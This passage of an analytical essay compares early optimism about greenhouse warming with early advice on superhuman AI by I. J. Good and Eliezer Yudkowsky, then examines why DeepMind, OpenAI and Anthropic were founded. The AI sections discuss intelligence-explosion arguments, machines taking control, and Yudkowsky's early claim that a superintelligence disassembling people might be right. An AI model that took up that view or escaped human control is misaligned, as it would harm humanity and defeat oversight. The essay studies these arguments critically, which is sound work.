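The experts' later change of mind also casts doubt on this answer. In 1965 Revelle's group thought the warming might be harmful but still did not suggest burning less fossil fuel. *NAS panel is concerned over atmospheric CO2 buildup* (Bennett, 1977) reports that a National Academy of Sciences panel, more alarmed than Revelle's group, foresaw a rise of as much as 6°C over the next century or two and called this the chief problem with the world's continued dependence on fossil fuels. The panel recommended extensive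 further study. Even people who had corrected the value judgement did not go on to recommend the action that now seems obvious, so it is doubtful that a more pessimistic Arrhenius would have reduced coal use much in 1908.

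## How warming came to be judged harmful

Callendar ended his 1938 paper by welcoming the warming he thought he had found. Burning fossil fuel, he wrote, "is likely to prove beneficial to mankind in several ways", apart from the heat and power it supplied. He said that slightly higher temperatures would help farmers at the northern edge of cultivation, that well-placed plants grew in direct proportion to the carbon dioxide in the air, and that "the return of the deadly glaciers should be delayed indefinitely". Raw Story's *How the burning of fossil fuels was linked to a warming* (2013) reprints the passage.

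Callendar expected only a small change. The World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022) cites his projection of 0.39°C of warming for the twenty-first century as a sign of how little he foresaw. At his figure of 2°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, that much warming takes about 14% more of the gas. On his reasoning, a good field would then yield about 14% more and hardly anyone would notice the change in the weather, so someone who believed those numbers had no obvious reason to object.

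Few people objected to the prospect of warming. Weart found the same optimism in the popular press, including a 1950 *Saturday Evening Post* article that anticipated "vast new food-producing areas" farther north. Alfred Lotka, who in 1924 expected the sea to absorb 95% of the carbon dioxide, thought that burning the world's fossil carbon would carry humanity "into a safer harbor" of universal prosperity.

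### The first warnings

Plass was among the first to call the warming a problem, though he still partly held the older view that it was beneficial. In American Scientist in 1956, he described the warming of the previous fifty years as a "general amelioration of the climate", and in the same sentence warned that it would become "an increasingly serious problem" as industry grew.

He was worried about the total amount of carbon dioxide that people would release. Allowing for industrial growth, he estimated that they would use up the known coal and oil in about 1,000 years and add 17 times as much of the gas as the air then held. Even if the sea had time to come into balance with the air, the Earth would warm by 13.4°C. If the sea also had time to dissolve calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk and shells, it could hold more of the gas, and the warming would be 7°C. He treated 7°C as the minimum,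 and thought that a warming of perhaps 4°C would give most of the Earth a tropical climate. He wrote of "a serious problem to future generations" and the great cost of taking the gas out of the air again, but he did not mention specific damage such as floods or failed harvests.

Revelle was more specific. Time's *One Big Greenhouse*, from May 1956, reports his reasoning that a warmer sea would give off carbon dioxide and more water vapour, which would add to the warming until the ice of Greenland and Antarctica melted and flooded the coasts. The magazine added that he had "not reached the stage of warning against this catastrophe".

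A year later Revelle told a congressional committee that carbon dioxide could easily rise by about 20%, which would move the lines of equal temperature and rainfall north and turn southern California and a good part of Texas into "real deserts". Johnson (2020), in *In 1957, Climate Scientist Warned Congress That Fossil-Fueled Global Warming Could Turn*, reprints the testimony and considers Revelle's understanding proven correct. That is too generous, because carbon dioxide passed the 20% mark in 2004 and, although the region has become hotter and drier, Texas has not turned to desert on anything like that scale. Revelle himself had been more modest in 1956, when he told congressmen, "Only God knows whether what I am saying is true or not," after explaining how the dry belt might shift.

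According to the American Institute of Physics' *Impacts of Climate Change* (2025), the physicist Edward Teller told a meeting of chemists in 1957 that a 10% rise in carbon dioxide, which he expected by 2000, would melt enough ice to flood New York and Holland. Carbon dioxide had risen by about 17% by 2000, but neither place is under water.

In 1963 the Conservation Foundation, a private American body, brought Plass and Keeling together with experts on fisheries, farming and other subjects. Oil companies paid for most of the meeting. The participants concluded that if people kept burning fossil fuels, "the earth will be changed, more than likely for the worse". They suspected forests would grow better but could not tell whether fisheries would gain or lose. They were confident only that melting glaciers would raise sea level, and they put no numbers or probabilities on any of these predictions.

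So the first people to call warming harmful had little more evidence than Callendar had for calling it good. Among other things, the public's opinion of industry had changed. Weart describes how fallout from nuclear tests, and then the pesticide DDT, made people ready to believe that human activity could damage the whole planet. When Plass wrote about carbon dioxide for *Scientific American* in 1959, he said only that the coming warming would be a good test of his theory. The editors added a photograph of factories belching coal smoke, with a caption about man upsetting "the balance of natural processes". AIP writes that by the early 1970s, a few degrees of warming "no longer sounded benign".

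A change of mood is not a reason to think that warming does harm. There were better reasons, but most of them came later.

### A faster warming

In 1970, some experts still saw nothing to fear from warming. Helmut Landsberg, a veteran climatologist, wrote that year that the rise in carbon dioxide might at worst bring 2°C of warming over the next 400 years, which "can hardly be called cataclysmic". He trusted the climate record, having written in 1946, "We can safely accept the past performance as an adequate guide for the future."

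Landsberg's conclusion followed from his numbers, since two degrees over 400 years is half a degree a century, which nobody would notice in a lifetime. But the American Institute of Physics notes that he assumed carbon dioxide would keep rising at the then-current rate, so he left out growth in fuel use, as Arrhenius and Callendar had before him.

Converting each man's figures to the same units shows that they had slow warming in mind. Piers Forster and colleagues, who update the main climate indicators every year, estimated that human activity actually warmed the Earth by 0.27°C per decade from 2015 to 2024.

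| Source of the figure | Warming | Rate per century |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, at the 1896 rate of burning | 5.5°C in 3,000 years | 0.2°C |
| Callendar, for his own time | 0.03°C a decade | 0.3°C |
| Landsberg, in 1970 | 2°C in 400 years | 0.5°C |
| Plass, at the 1950s rate of burning | 1.1°C a century | 1.1°C |
| Forster and colleagues, for 2015 to 2024 | 0.27°C a decade | 2.7°C |

The recent rate is about fifteen times what Arrhenius's figures imply. At that speed, his 5.5°C would take about 200 years.

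An amount of warming that would be harmless if it came slowly can do harm if it comes quickly. In the middle latitudes, the average temperature drops by very roughly 1°C for every 150 km towards the pole. If the Earth warms by 0.2°C a century, the climate that suits a given kind of tree moves about 30 km in that time, or 300 metres a year. Pollen in old lake mud suggests that trees spread at about that speed after the last ice age. At 2.7°C a century, the climate moves about 4 km a year, and the trees fall behind. Farmers can change crops faster than a forest can move, but they still have to replace barns, dams and irrigation channels built for the old climate.

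The 1977 National Academy of Sciences panel wrote that world society could probably adjust, "given sufficient time and a sufficient degree of international cooperation", but that over shorter times the effects might be "adverse, perhaps even catastrophic".

By then there was a good argument that the warming would come soon. In *Climatic change* (1975), a paper in *Science*, the American geochemist Wallace Broecker argued that a natural cooling since 1940 had hidden the effect of carbon dioxide. He thought the cooling would soon end and that, because carbon dioxide was rising exponentially, the Earth would become warmer early in the next century than at any time in the past 1,000 years. He added that this depended on man-made dust having little effect. The timing of his prediction proved very good, and it put the warming within the lifetime of his younger readers.

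### A larger warming, and the sea

Warming can do harm even when it is slow. If 5.5°C of warming lasted for 3,000 years, most or all of Greenland's ice would probably melt, and that alone would raise the sea by about 7 metres. Spread evenly, this is about 23 cm a century, not much more than the rise in the twentieth century. People could abandon low-lying land gradually, but they would still lose it. At Arrhenius's pace, the flooding would be a long expense rather than a catastrophe, and future generations would have to bear it whether or not their harvests had improved.

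The Academy had been calmer in 1966, when another of its panels warned against "dire predictions of drastic climatic changes". The members pointed out that the climate had changed by similar amounts in the geological past, and that such changes "did not stop the steady evolution of civilization". This was weak comfort, because the last warming of 4 or 5°C came at the end of the last ice age, when there were no cities and very few farms. The natural changes that civilisation has lived through were much smaller.

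For years, the loss of coastal land was the only harm from warming that everyone could agree on. All Our Yesterdays' *CO2 Newsletter Vol. 2, no. 2*, which reproduces an issue from around 1981, describes a continuing debate over whether a warmer world would be better or worse on the whole. But it points out that melting ice now above sea level "can only bring a worldwide loss of coastal land areas".

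Nobody could say how much land the rising sea would flood, or when. The 1977 panel suggested a sea-level rise of about 5 metres within 300 years. Physics Today's *Climate change impacts* (2015) recounts that estimates for 2100 ran from a few tenths of a metre to a few metres until the mid-1980s. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lowered the upper limit to about half a metre. It kept that figure in 2007 but explicitly excluded any extra rise from ice sheets surging into the ocean, an exclusion many readers missed.

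### Effects that nobody had counted

Arrhenius and Callendar counted milder winters, longer growing seasons and better-fed plants as benefits, and all of these effects are real. The studies of the 1970s and 1980s mostly added harms. In 1979 an Academy panel noted that the extra carbon dioxide would make the oceans more acidic. In 1983 another listed deaths in heat waves, thawing ground under Arctic buildings and roads, and insects carrying disease into new places. A report that Congress ordered from the Environmental Protection Agency in 1986 added forests that could not adapt quickly enough, salt water over most of the country's coastal marshes, and rivers that ran high too early in the year because snow melted sooner.

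The methods improved too. The 1977 panel had reasoned from general principles and admitted that it could not specify the effects on farming. By 1983 researchers were comparing soybean yields with past weather, simulating how wheat grows, and calculating how much seawater expands as it warms. Later in the decade some also allowed for farmers switching from corn to other crops, which made the estimates fairer to the optimists.

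A list like this can mislead, because people who look for damage will find some. The better studies also included gains, such as an Arctic Ocean open to ships. The 1983 panel gave a reason to expect the unlisted effects to be bad on balance: "In our calm assessment we may be overlooking things that should alarm us." Farms, ports and forests are adapted to their current climate, so an unexpected change is more likely to hurt them than to help. For example, scientists had predicted since the 1980s that warming would spread carriers of disease, but they did not foresee that bark beetles would multiply without hard winters and devastate forests in the American West.

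Experts who agreed about the damage still disagreed about what to do. The Academy and the Environmental Protection Agency published reports at almost the same time in 1983 and roughly agreed on the likely effects. The agency's experts implied that work on new energy policies should start immediately. The Academy's panel recommended only more research, and in the summary, which was all that most reporters read, it expressed confidence that civilisation would adapt. From then on, experts argued less about the third link, value, and more about the fourth, action.

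### Who gains and who loses

The same warming can be good for one country and bad for another. Revelle told Congress in 1957 that an ice-free Arctic would be to Russia's advantage. Budyko warned in 1962 that industrial growth might bring drastic warming within a century or so, but in the 1970s he welcomed warming. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was preparing its first report, in 1990, Russian climatologists argued that warming would have important benefits. The panel's experts on impacts acknowledged possible gains in the north and could not say whether doubling carbon dioxide would raise or lower the amount of food the world could grow. They also warned that the sea might rise by a metre by 2100 and displace tens of millions of people.

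In 1997 the panel examined seven regions separately. It found that the well-managed farms of Europe and North America might gain from modest warming, but it called Africa "the continent most vulnerable", partly because much of it was already short of water and poor people have less to spend on adapting. According to the American Institute of Physics, earlier research had concentrated on the developed countries where scientists lived and found their funding, so villages in the Andes and Himalayas that depend on glaciers for water got little attention until the late 1990s.

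Arrhenius had the same blind spot, since he expected colder regions, including his own, to gain most. In 1980 an Academy panel on the economics of warming offered a different reassurance, that people whose climate got worse could move somewhere better, as they often had before. Moving is easier for a family in Texas than for one in Bangladesh, which would have to find a country willing to let it in.

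### How the early optimism has held up

Callendar was right about the glaciers. The Potsdam Institute's 2016 study estimated that the next ice age would be some 50,000 years away even without industry, but it also found that the Earth had narrowly missed the start of one before the industrial revolution. With about 240 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air instead of 280, the ice would probably have begun to grow.

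Later estimates of the date differ. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Stephen Barker and colleagues matched the ice ages of the past million years to slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt. They concluded that, without human emissions, the next one would begin within about 11,000 years. Even on that earlier date, holding off the ice is worth very little to anyone alive now or to their great-grandchildren. But Callendar could not have known the date, and in the early 1970s some scientists still suspected that an ice age might come within a few centuries. If they had been right, he would have had a strong case.

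Economists have tested the other half of the early optimism, the idea that a little warming does more good than harm. The idea is reasonable, since cold kills many people, heating costs money, and carbon dioxide helps some crops. In 2009 the economist Richard Tol drew a curve through 14 published estimates and found that the world would gain on balance from warming of up to about 2°C. In 2014 he published a correction because two of the estimates were missing their minus signs. The corrected curve, which also included newer studies, showed losses at every level of warming.

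Even the original curve gave no reason to burn more coal in 2009. On that curve, the gain peaked at about 1°C of warming and shrank beyond that. The Earth has warmed by about 1.4°C since the nineteenth century, so a policy-maker who believed in the gain would still want warming to stop.

The high estimates have had problems too. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute estimated in *Nature* that climate change would leave the world's income 19% lower within about 26 years than it would otherwise be. Other economists then found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had distorted the result. Leaving that country out cut the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. The team's revised estimate for mid-century was 17%, close to the original but much less certain.

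Researchers still disagree widely, mainly about the size of the loss. Timothy Neal and colleagues argued in 2025 that most models wrongly include only the harm each country suffers from its own weather, when a drought abroad also raises its food prices. Allowing for this, they estimated that 4°C of warming would reduce income per person by about 40%, compared with 11% under the older method. In the same year, five scientists writing for the US Department of Energy argued that warming does less economic damage than people commonly believe. Measuring the loss in money also hides part of the harm, because a farmer in Niger who loses half of a tiny income barely changes the world total.

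Callendar's judgment was reasonable given his figures, but those figures were much too small. He was considering less than half a degree of warming over more than a century, and even now it would be hard to show that such a small, slow change does harm.

Arrhenius had less excuse. The slow pace he expected justified his calm, but in 1908 he welcomed a warming of 4°C and listed only its benefits. The Scottish geologist Charles Maclaren had pointed out in 1842 that the ice sheets must have lowered the sea by hundreds of feet, so Arrhenius could easily have asked what would happen if the remaining ice melted. He had also spent a year calculating that a climate only 4 or 5°C colder had buried Scandinavia in ice, which gave him unusually good reason to suspect that 4°C of warming would do harm as well.

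## Good and Yudkowsky: early AI advice that its authors reversed

Two early writers on superhuman AI corrected their own hopes for it, whereas other people had to correct Arrhenius's hopes for a warmer world. I. J. Good, a British statistician, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, each argued that there would be an intelligence explosion, which is rapid growth in machine ability once machines can design better machines. Both first advised people to bring it about quickly. They later came to fear that it would wipe out humanity, but still accepted the argument that it would happen.

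### Good's argument

During the Second World War, Good worked with the mathematician Alan Turing on breaking German codes, using some of the first electronic computers. Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing as writing in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) explained why machines might improve quickly. Once people had built a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. He thought this would lead either to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

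In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reckoned that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and human forms appeared only in the last million or so. At many times the cost, people could then build a machine with the intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

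The best-known version of the argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make.

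The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make a man in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would do so before the end of the twentieth century.

Most of the argument follows from the definition, but the explosion does not, because a machine that can design a better machine may make it only slightly better. Suppose a machine that scores 100 designs one that scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on the last, but the score never reaches 120. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he needed a further premise about how large the later improvements would be.

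Good gave his advice in the first sentence of the paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Later in the paper, he added that the machine would be the last invention people needed only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, that people who quote Good usually leave out both the opening sentence and the condition.

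The condition is also circular, because people were to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but could trust its answer only if it was already docile. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

### One word changed

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a short biography. He playfully wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After his death in 2009, his longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat, who printed the relevant passage. Barrat's version is the best source for the wording, although it has one omission.

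Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he said he had written during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" His reason was that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he compared people to lemmings.

International competition worried Good much less in 1962 than in 1998. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, and if America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and "presumably decide to connect themselves together". By 1998 he no longer expected the rivalry to end that way. He still believed in an intelligence explosion and still thought that a good result depended on controlling the machines, but he no longer believed that people would manage to control them.

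Barrat's description of this as a U-turn is a little strong, because Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and in 1998 he wrote only that he suspected it. He also withdrew his call for haste without calling for a stop or giving any other new advice, since there is not much to recommend if nobody can prevent the machines from taking over.

### Yudkowsky's case for hurrying

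When he was seventeen, Yudkowsky announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* in a mailing list message, *Sites* (1996). He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of minds smarter than human ones. The essay included an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The blogger Laurel Papworth reprints a version of its opening. Computing speed doubles every two years. If machines as intelligent as people take over the research, their speed doubles after two years, so they can do the next two years' work in one. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, when the speed would in theory become infinite. Yudkowsky's figures put the Singularity in 2021, and he wrote that he would like to do it sooner.

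In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to build a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. This program would begin less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. Without special effort, he expected AI around 2020. But he thought nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, had about an even chance of arriving by 2010, and he expected a war fought with it to follow, which might kill everyone, so he thought AI had to come first. He wrote that people could not safely "be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get", and he was ready to move the work to Australia or China if American laws got in the way.

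Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, gave further reasons for haste. About 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent those deaths. He argued that any attempt to delay the technology would push it into secret projects run by rogue states or terrorists. Sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he wrote that with a superintelligence "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive".

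He relied on the belief that a superintelligence would be ethical, which he had begun to doubt. In an April 2001 revision he recalled, "There was a point where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical." He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether a superintelligence's ethics would look kind to humans. If it decided to break people up for spare atoms, he wrote, perhaps "the superintelligences are right and we are wrong".

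This made Yudkowsky's value judgement almost impossible to refute. Arrhenius promised better harvests and milder weather, which later scientists could check. But if a superintelligence is right by definition, no result counts against building one. In his *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), Yudkowsky had already written that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors".

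He also acted on his advice. In July 2000 he and others started the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. When a member of the mailing list asked whether it meant to do research or to exercise a belief system, Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." MIRI, which examined Arrhenius's case in 2013, had therefore begun with the opposite of the advice it later gave.

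### The belief that changed

Despite his doubts, Yudkowsky at first kept planning to build an AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated benevolence as something that programmers have to design into a machine, which would be unnecessary if intelligence guaranteed benevolence.

Yudkowsky (2008) explained why in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He had believed that if humanity survived long enough, the explosion would happen and the resulting AI would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Even after he accepted that friendliness needed work, he did not feel the work could fail. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that, to the extent that they were coherent, they would have killed everyone.

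He credits this to an insight into optimisation, the search for whatever scores best by some criterion. A better search finds higher-scoring results but doesn't improve the criterion. A stronger chess program, for example, wins more games but is no more likely to let a child win. Only a few of the criteria that a powerful machine could use would lead to a world people want, and greater intelligence doesn't make the machine more likely to use one of them.

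The change reversed his advice but not his account of the explosion. The rule in *The Plan to Singularity* for choosing between actions is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and add the results. Suppose a nanotechnological war is worth −1, and a future with neither war nor superhuman AI is worth 0. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| | Hurry | Wait |
|---|---|---|
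| Chance of nanotechnological war | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of superhuman AI | 70% | 50% |
| Total if the AI is worth +1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total if the AI is worth −1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The probabilities are the same in both cases, but hurrying is better in the first and worse in the second. A faster intelligence explosion brings the result sooner, good or bad, so evidence that the explosion was real would have made the younger Yudkowsky hurry more and made the older one more anxious to wait.

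The same figures may help to explain why he kept going in 2001. Hurrying also makes a war less likely, so it is the better choice if the chance of a good AI is at least one in four. A person who feared nanotechnology that much could have serious doubts about AI and still want it soon. But 2010 passed without any nanotechnology weapons. With no war to avoid, hurrying makes sense only if the AI is more likely to be good than bad.

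Yudkowsky's new rule was much stricter: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that this was risky too. He expected that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful system, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose to one that didn't. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there was no point in finishing sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. Legg's objection is strong if a more careful group could have won the race, but Nesov has a strong answer if no group knew how to make the machine safe.

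Yudkowsky has since gone further, publishing a book with Nate Soares in 2025 whose conclusion is its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His influence has not always discouraged people from building AI. According to a hostile review of the book in the New Statesman (2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested that Yudkowsky deserves the Nobel Peace Prize.

### The same link, or a different one

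Yudkowsky and Arrhenius each described a mechanism and assumed that its result would be good. Arrhenius listed the benefits of warming but overlooked sea-level rise. Yudkowsky, by his own later account, was wrong to assume that intelligence would itself make the outcome good.

Good's mistake was closer to the last link, action. He thought the intelligence explosion would be good only if people could control the machine, but he recommended building one early, before anyone knew how to control it. Ekholm would have made a similar mistake if he had advised people to start burning extra coal as soon as possible, provided someone later found a way to stop the warming.

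Good and Yudkowsky also got the pace wrong, but they expected change too soon, while Arrhenius expected it too late. Arrhenius thought carbon dioxide would take many centuries to double, so his optimism gave nobody a reason to act right away. Good expected his machine by 1978 and later by 2000, and Yudkowsky aimed for 2005. These early dates made their advice urgent, though it rested on a mistaken judgement of value.

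People have measured greenhouse warming and some of its damage, but nobody has built a machine that fits Good's definition, so we don't yet know whether the early AI advice was the opposite of what people should have done. Tests of present AI models bear on whether intelligence brings good aims with it, but Good and Yudkowsky's histories show only that two people who had thought about the question for years changed their minds.

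Yudkowsky's reversal is weaker evidence for his later view than it may seem. A critical essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. In September 2000 he told a mailing list that his course of action was "known to be significantly more promising" than any other. Someone who has been that sure of one answer and later of nearly the opposite should not be believed on his confidence alone. In his favour, he reversed even though he expected to lose by it. He wrote that people's status among AI builders drops sharply when they admit they are not ready to write code, and he had spent six years preparing to write it.

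### Whether there will be an explosion

The philosopher Max More was sure that people would one day build AI as intelligent as themselves, but doubted that it would immediately become drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection he had received.

His answer was a feedback loop in which a more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, and the more efficient code makes it more intelligent. If each gain produces a smaller one, the process dies out. If each produces an equal or larger one, it takes off. Climate feedbacks follow the same arithmetic, but the feedback fraction for warming is below one, while an intelligence takeoff needs a fraction of one or more, at least for a while.

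Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right, since all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck at about that level. But he argued that human intelligence did not design the human brain, so the point where evolution stopped is weak evidence of where a program that rewrites itself would stop. He guessed that a machine might stall near the human level for ten years at most.

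In an online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued that bursts in which things improve one another are common and usually run out quickly. By 2013 Yudkowsky was describing the central issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more capable a machine becomes by applying its current ability to improving itself. The last part of his report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls this an open problem, whereas Good had written "unquestionably".

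The doubling argument in *Staring into the Singularity* assumed that each doubling of speed takes the same amount of research as the last. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so suppose instead that each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before, while the machines doing the work are twice as fast.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last (r) | Years taken by the first four doublings | What happens |
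|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Speed runs away within 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Speed runs away within 8 years |
| 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady growth |
| 3 times | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Growth slows down |

When r is below 2, the total time is 4/(2 − r) years. A sceptic therefore has to show that the difficulty of finding ideas is growing faster than the machines' ability to find them, not just that it is growing. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth in every row, but perhaps only far above human ability.

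A better sceptical argument is that thinking can't speed up some parts of research, such as building chips and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would go ten times as fast. More intelligence would speed it up further only by shortening that last tenth.

By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. The loop Good described, in which machines design better machines, has therefore begun, though people are still part of it. Anyone who thought machines could never help with this was wrong. The loop began roughly where Yudkowsky had proposed in 2000, when he wanted to found an AI industry on tools that made programming cheaper.

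Hanson's objection has held up better, because it was about how long the gains would last. AI companies have also been buying far more computing power every year, which would have produced better systems even if people had written all the code. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show that the feedback has reached one. Better evidence would be progress that kept speeding up from one generation of AI to the next at a company whose staff and computing power stayed the same.

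## AI companies founded to reduce AI risk

Almost nobody acted on Arrhenius's theory, but people have spent a great deal of money acting on early arguments about AI risk. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable AI systems, and each had founders who thought such systems might be catastrophic. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave this danger as a reason to build them. If their reasoning was wrong, the harm is real, unlike the harm Sinick imagined in the greenhouse case.

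### What the founders wrote

DeepMind came first, and its founders' motives are the least documented. In 2008, Shane Legg warned Yudkowsky that a group insisting on safety first would probably lose the race. Two years later, he started DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". When Google bought the company in 2014, newspapers reported that the founders had insisted on an ethics board, though Google did not disclose who sat on it. Legg was worried about AI while he was building DeepMind, but that doesn't show that he built it to make AI safer.

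Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the emails in which its founders gave their reasons for starting it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints one that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not", in which case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI Email Archives*, both men had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, and had met Bostrom.

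By then Google owned DeepMind, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* says DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for starting OpenAI. Musk worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to an email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) OpenAI's public announcement did not mention the rivalry. It said that the damage human-level AI could do was as hard to imagine as its benefits, and that the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put everyone's good ahead of its own interests (OpenAI, 2015).

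OpenAI's most distinctive advice was to share AI widely, and its founders began to qualify this within a month. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails told Musk that giving the technology away "may increase the risk to the world". After Musk forwarded the message, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, explained the worry. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever said OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy until then "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

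The public wording had left some room for this. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement on the day of the launch. In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the copy on OpenAI's own site lacks the word "safely". On an early mission page, OpenAI also told readers to expect formal processes for keeping some technologies private.

Dario Amodei worked on AI risk at OpenAI before leaving with several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes their plan. A careful company would publish safety techniques for others to copy, attract the best staff with responsible practices so that rivals had to match them, and tell the public about the risks. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and he thought it would leave the overall risk from AI lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He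 wrote this more than five years later, as head of the company, so it is weaker evidence of motive than Altman's emails. But he acknowledges that although the plan works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### The premises

OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders reasoned in roughly the same way:

- Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
- The world is safer if careful people build it than if careless people do.
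- A company at the frontier, meaning one that builds the most capable systems of its day, can study those systems and influence other companies and governments.

Even if all of this is true, starting the company could still be a mistake, because the harm it does by making AI arrive sooner could outweigh the good it does by being careful.

Suppose, for illustration, that safety research halves the remaining risk every five years, and that a new company brings dangerous AI forward by d years. The lost research time multiplies the risk by 2^(d/5). To offset that increase, the company has to cut the total risk, including the risk from its competitors' systems, by 1 − 2^(−d/5) through its own efforts. A very small cut is enough if it brings AI forward by a few weeks, but the required cut is 13% for one year, 24% for two years and 50% for five.

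Amodei (2026) would object that researchers can learn more in some years than in others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive people much or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but says current models are full of useful evidence. If he is right, a company that moved the whole schedule forward early on lost only years in which researchers could have learned little.

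This is a good defence, but it covers only technical research. Legislators and diplomats needed those years too, and better models don't make them work faster. The defence also fails for any company that speeds up the later stage as well. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, and that this is starting to happen at Anthropic too.

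### Money, talent and rivalry

Critics think the founders' advice increased the risk it was meant to reduce. They say people who feared a reckless race added money, talented staff and new rivals to it.

The emails support part of this. When Greg Brockman was drafting OpenAI's announcement, Musk told him that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion. Donations came to only about a seventh of that. OpenAI (2024) reports less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff huge counteroffers, and OpenAI raised founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day. Two months later, Musk wrote that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". However, companies were bidding for researchers before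 OpenAI existed. The same emails mention one researcher earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and another with a verbal offer there of about $1.25 million.

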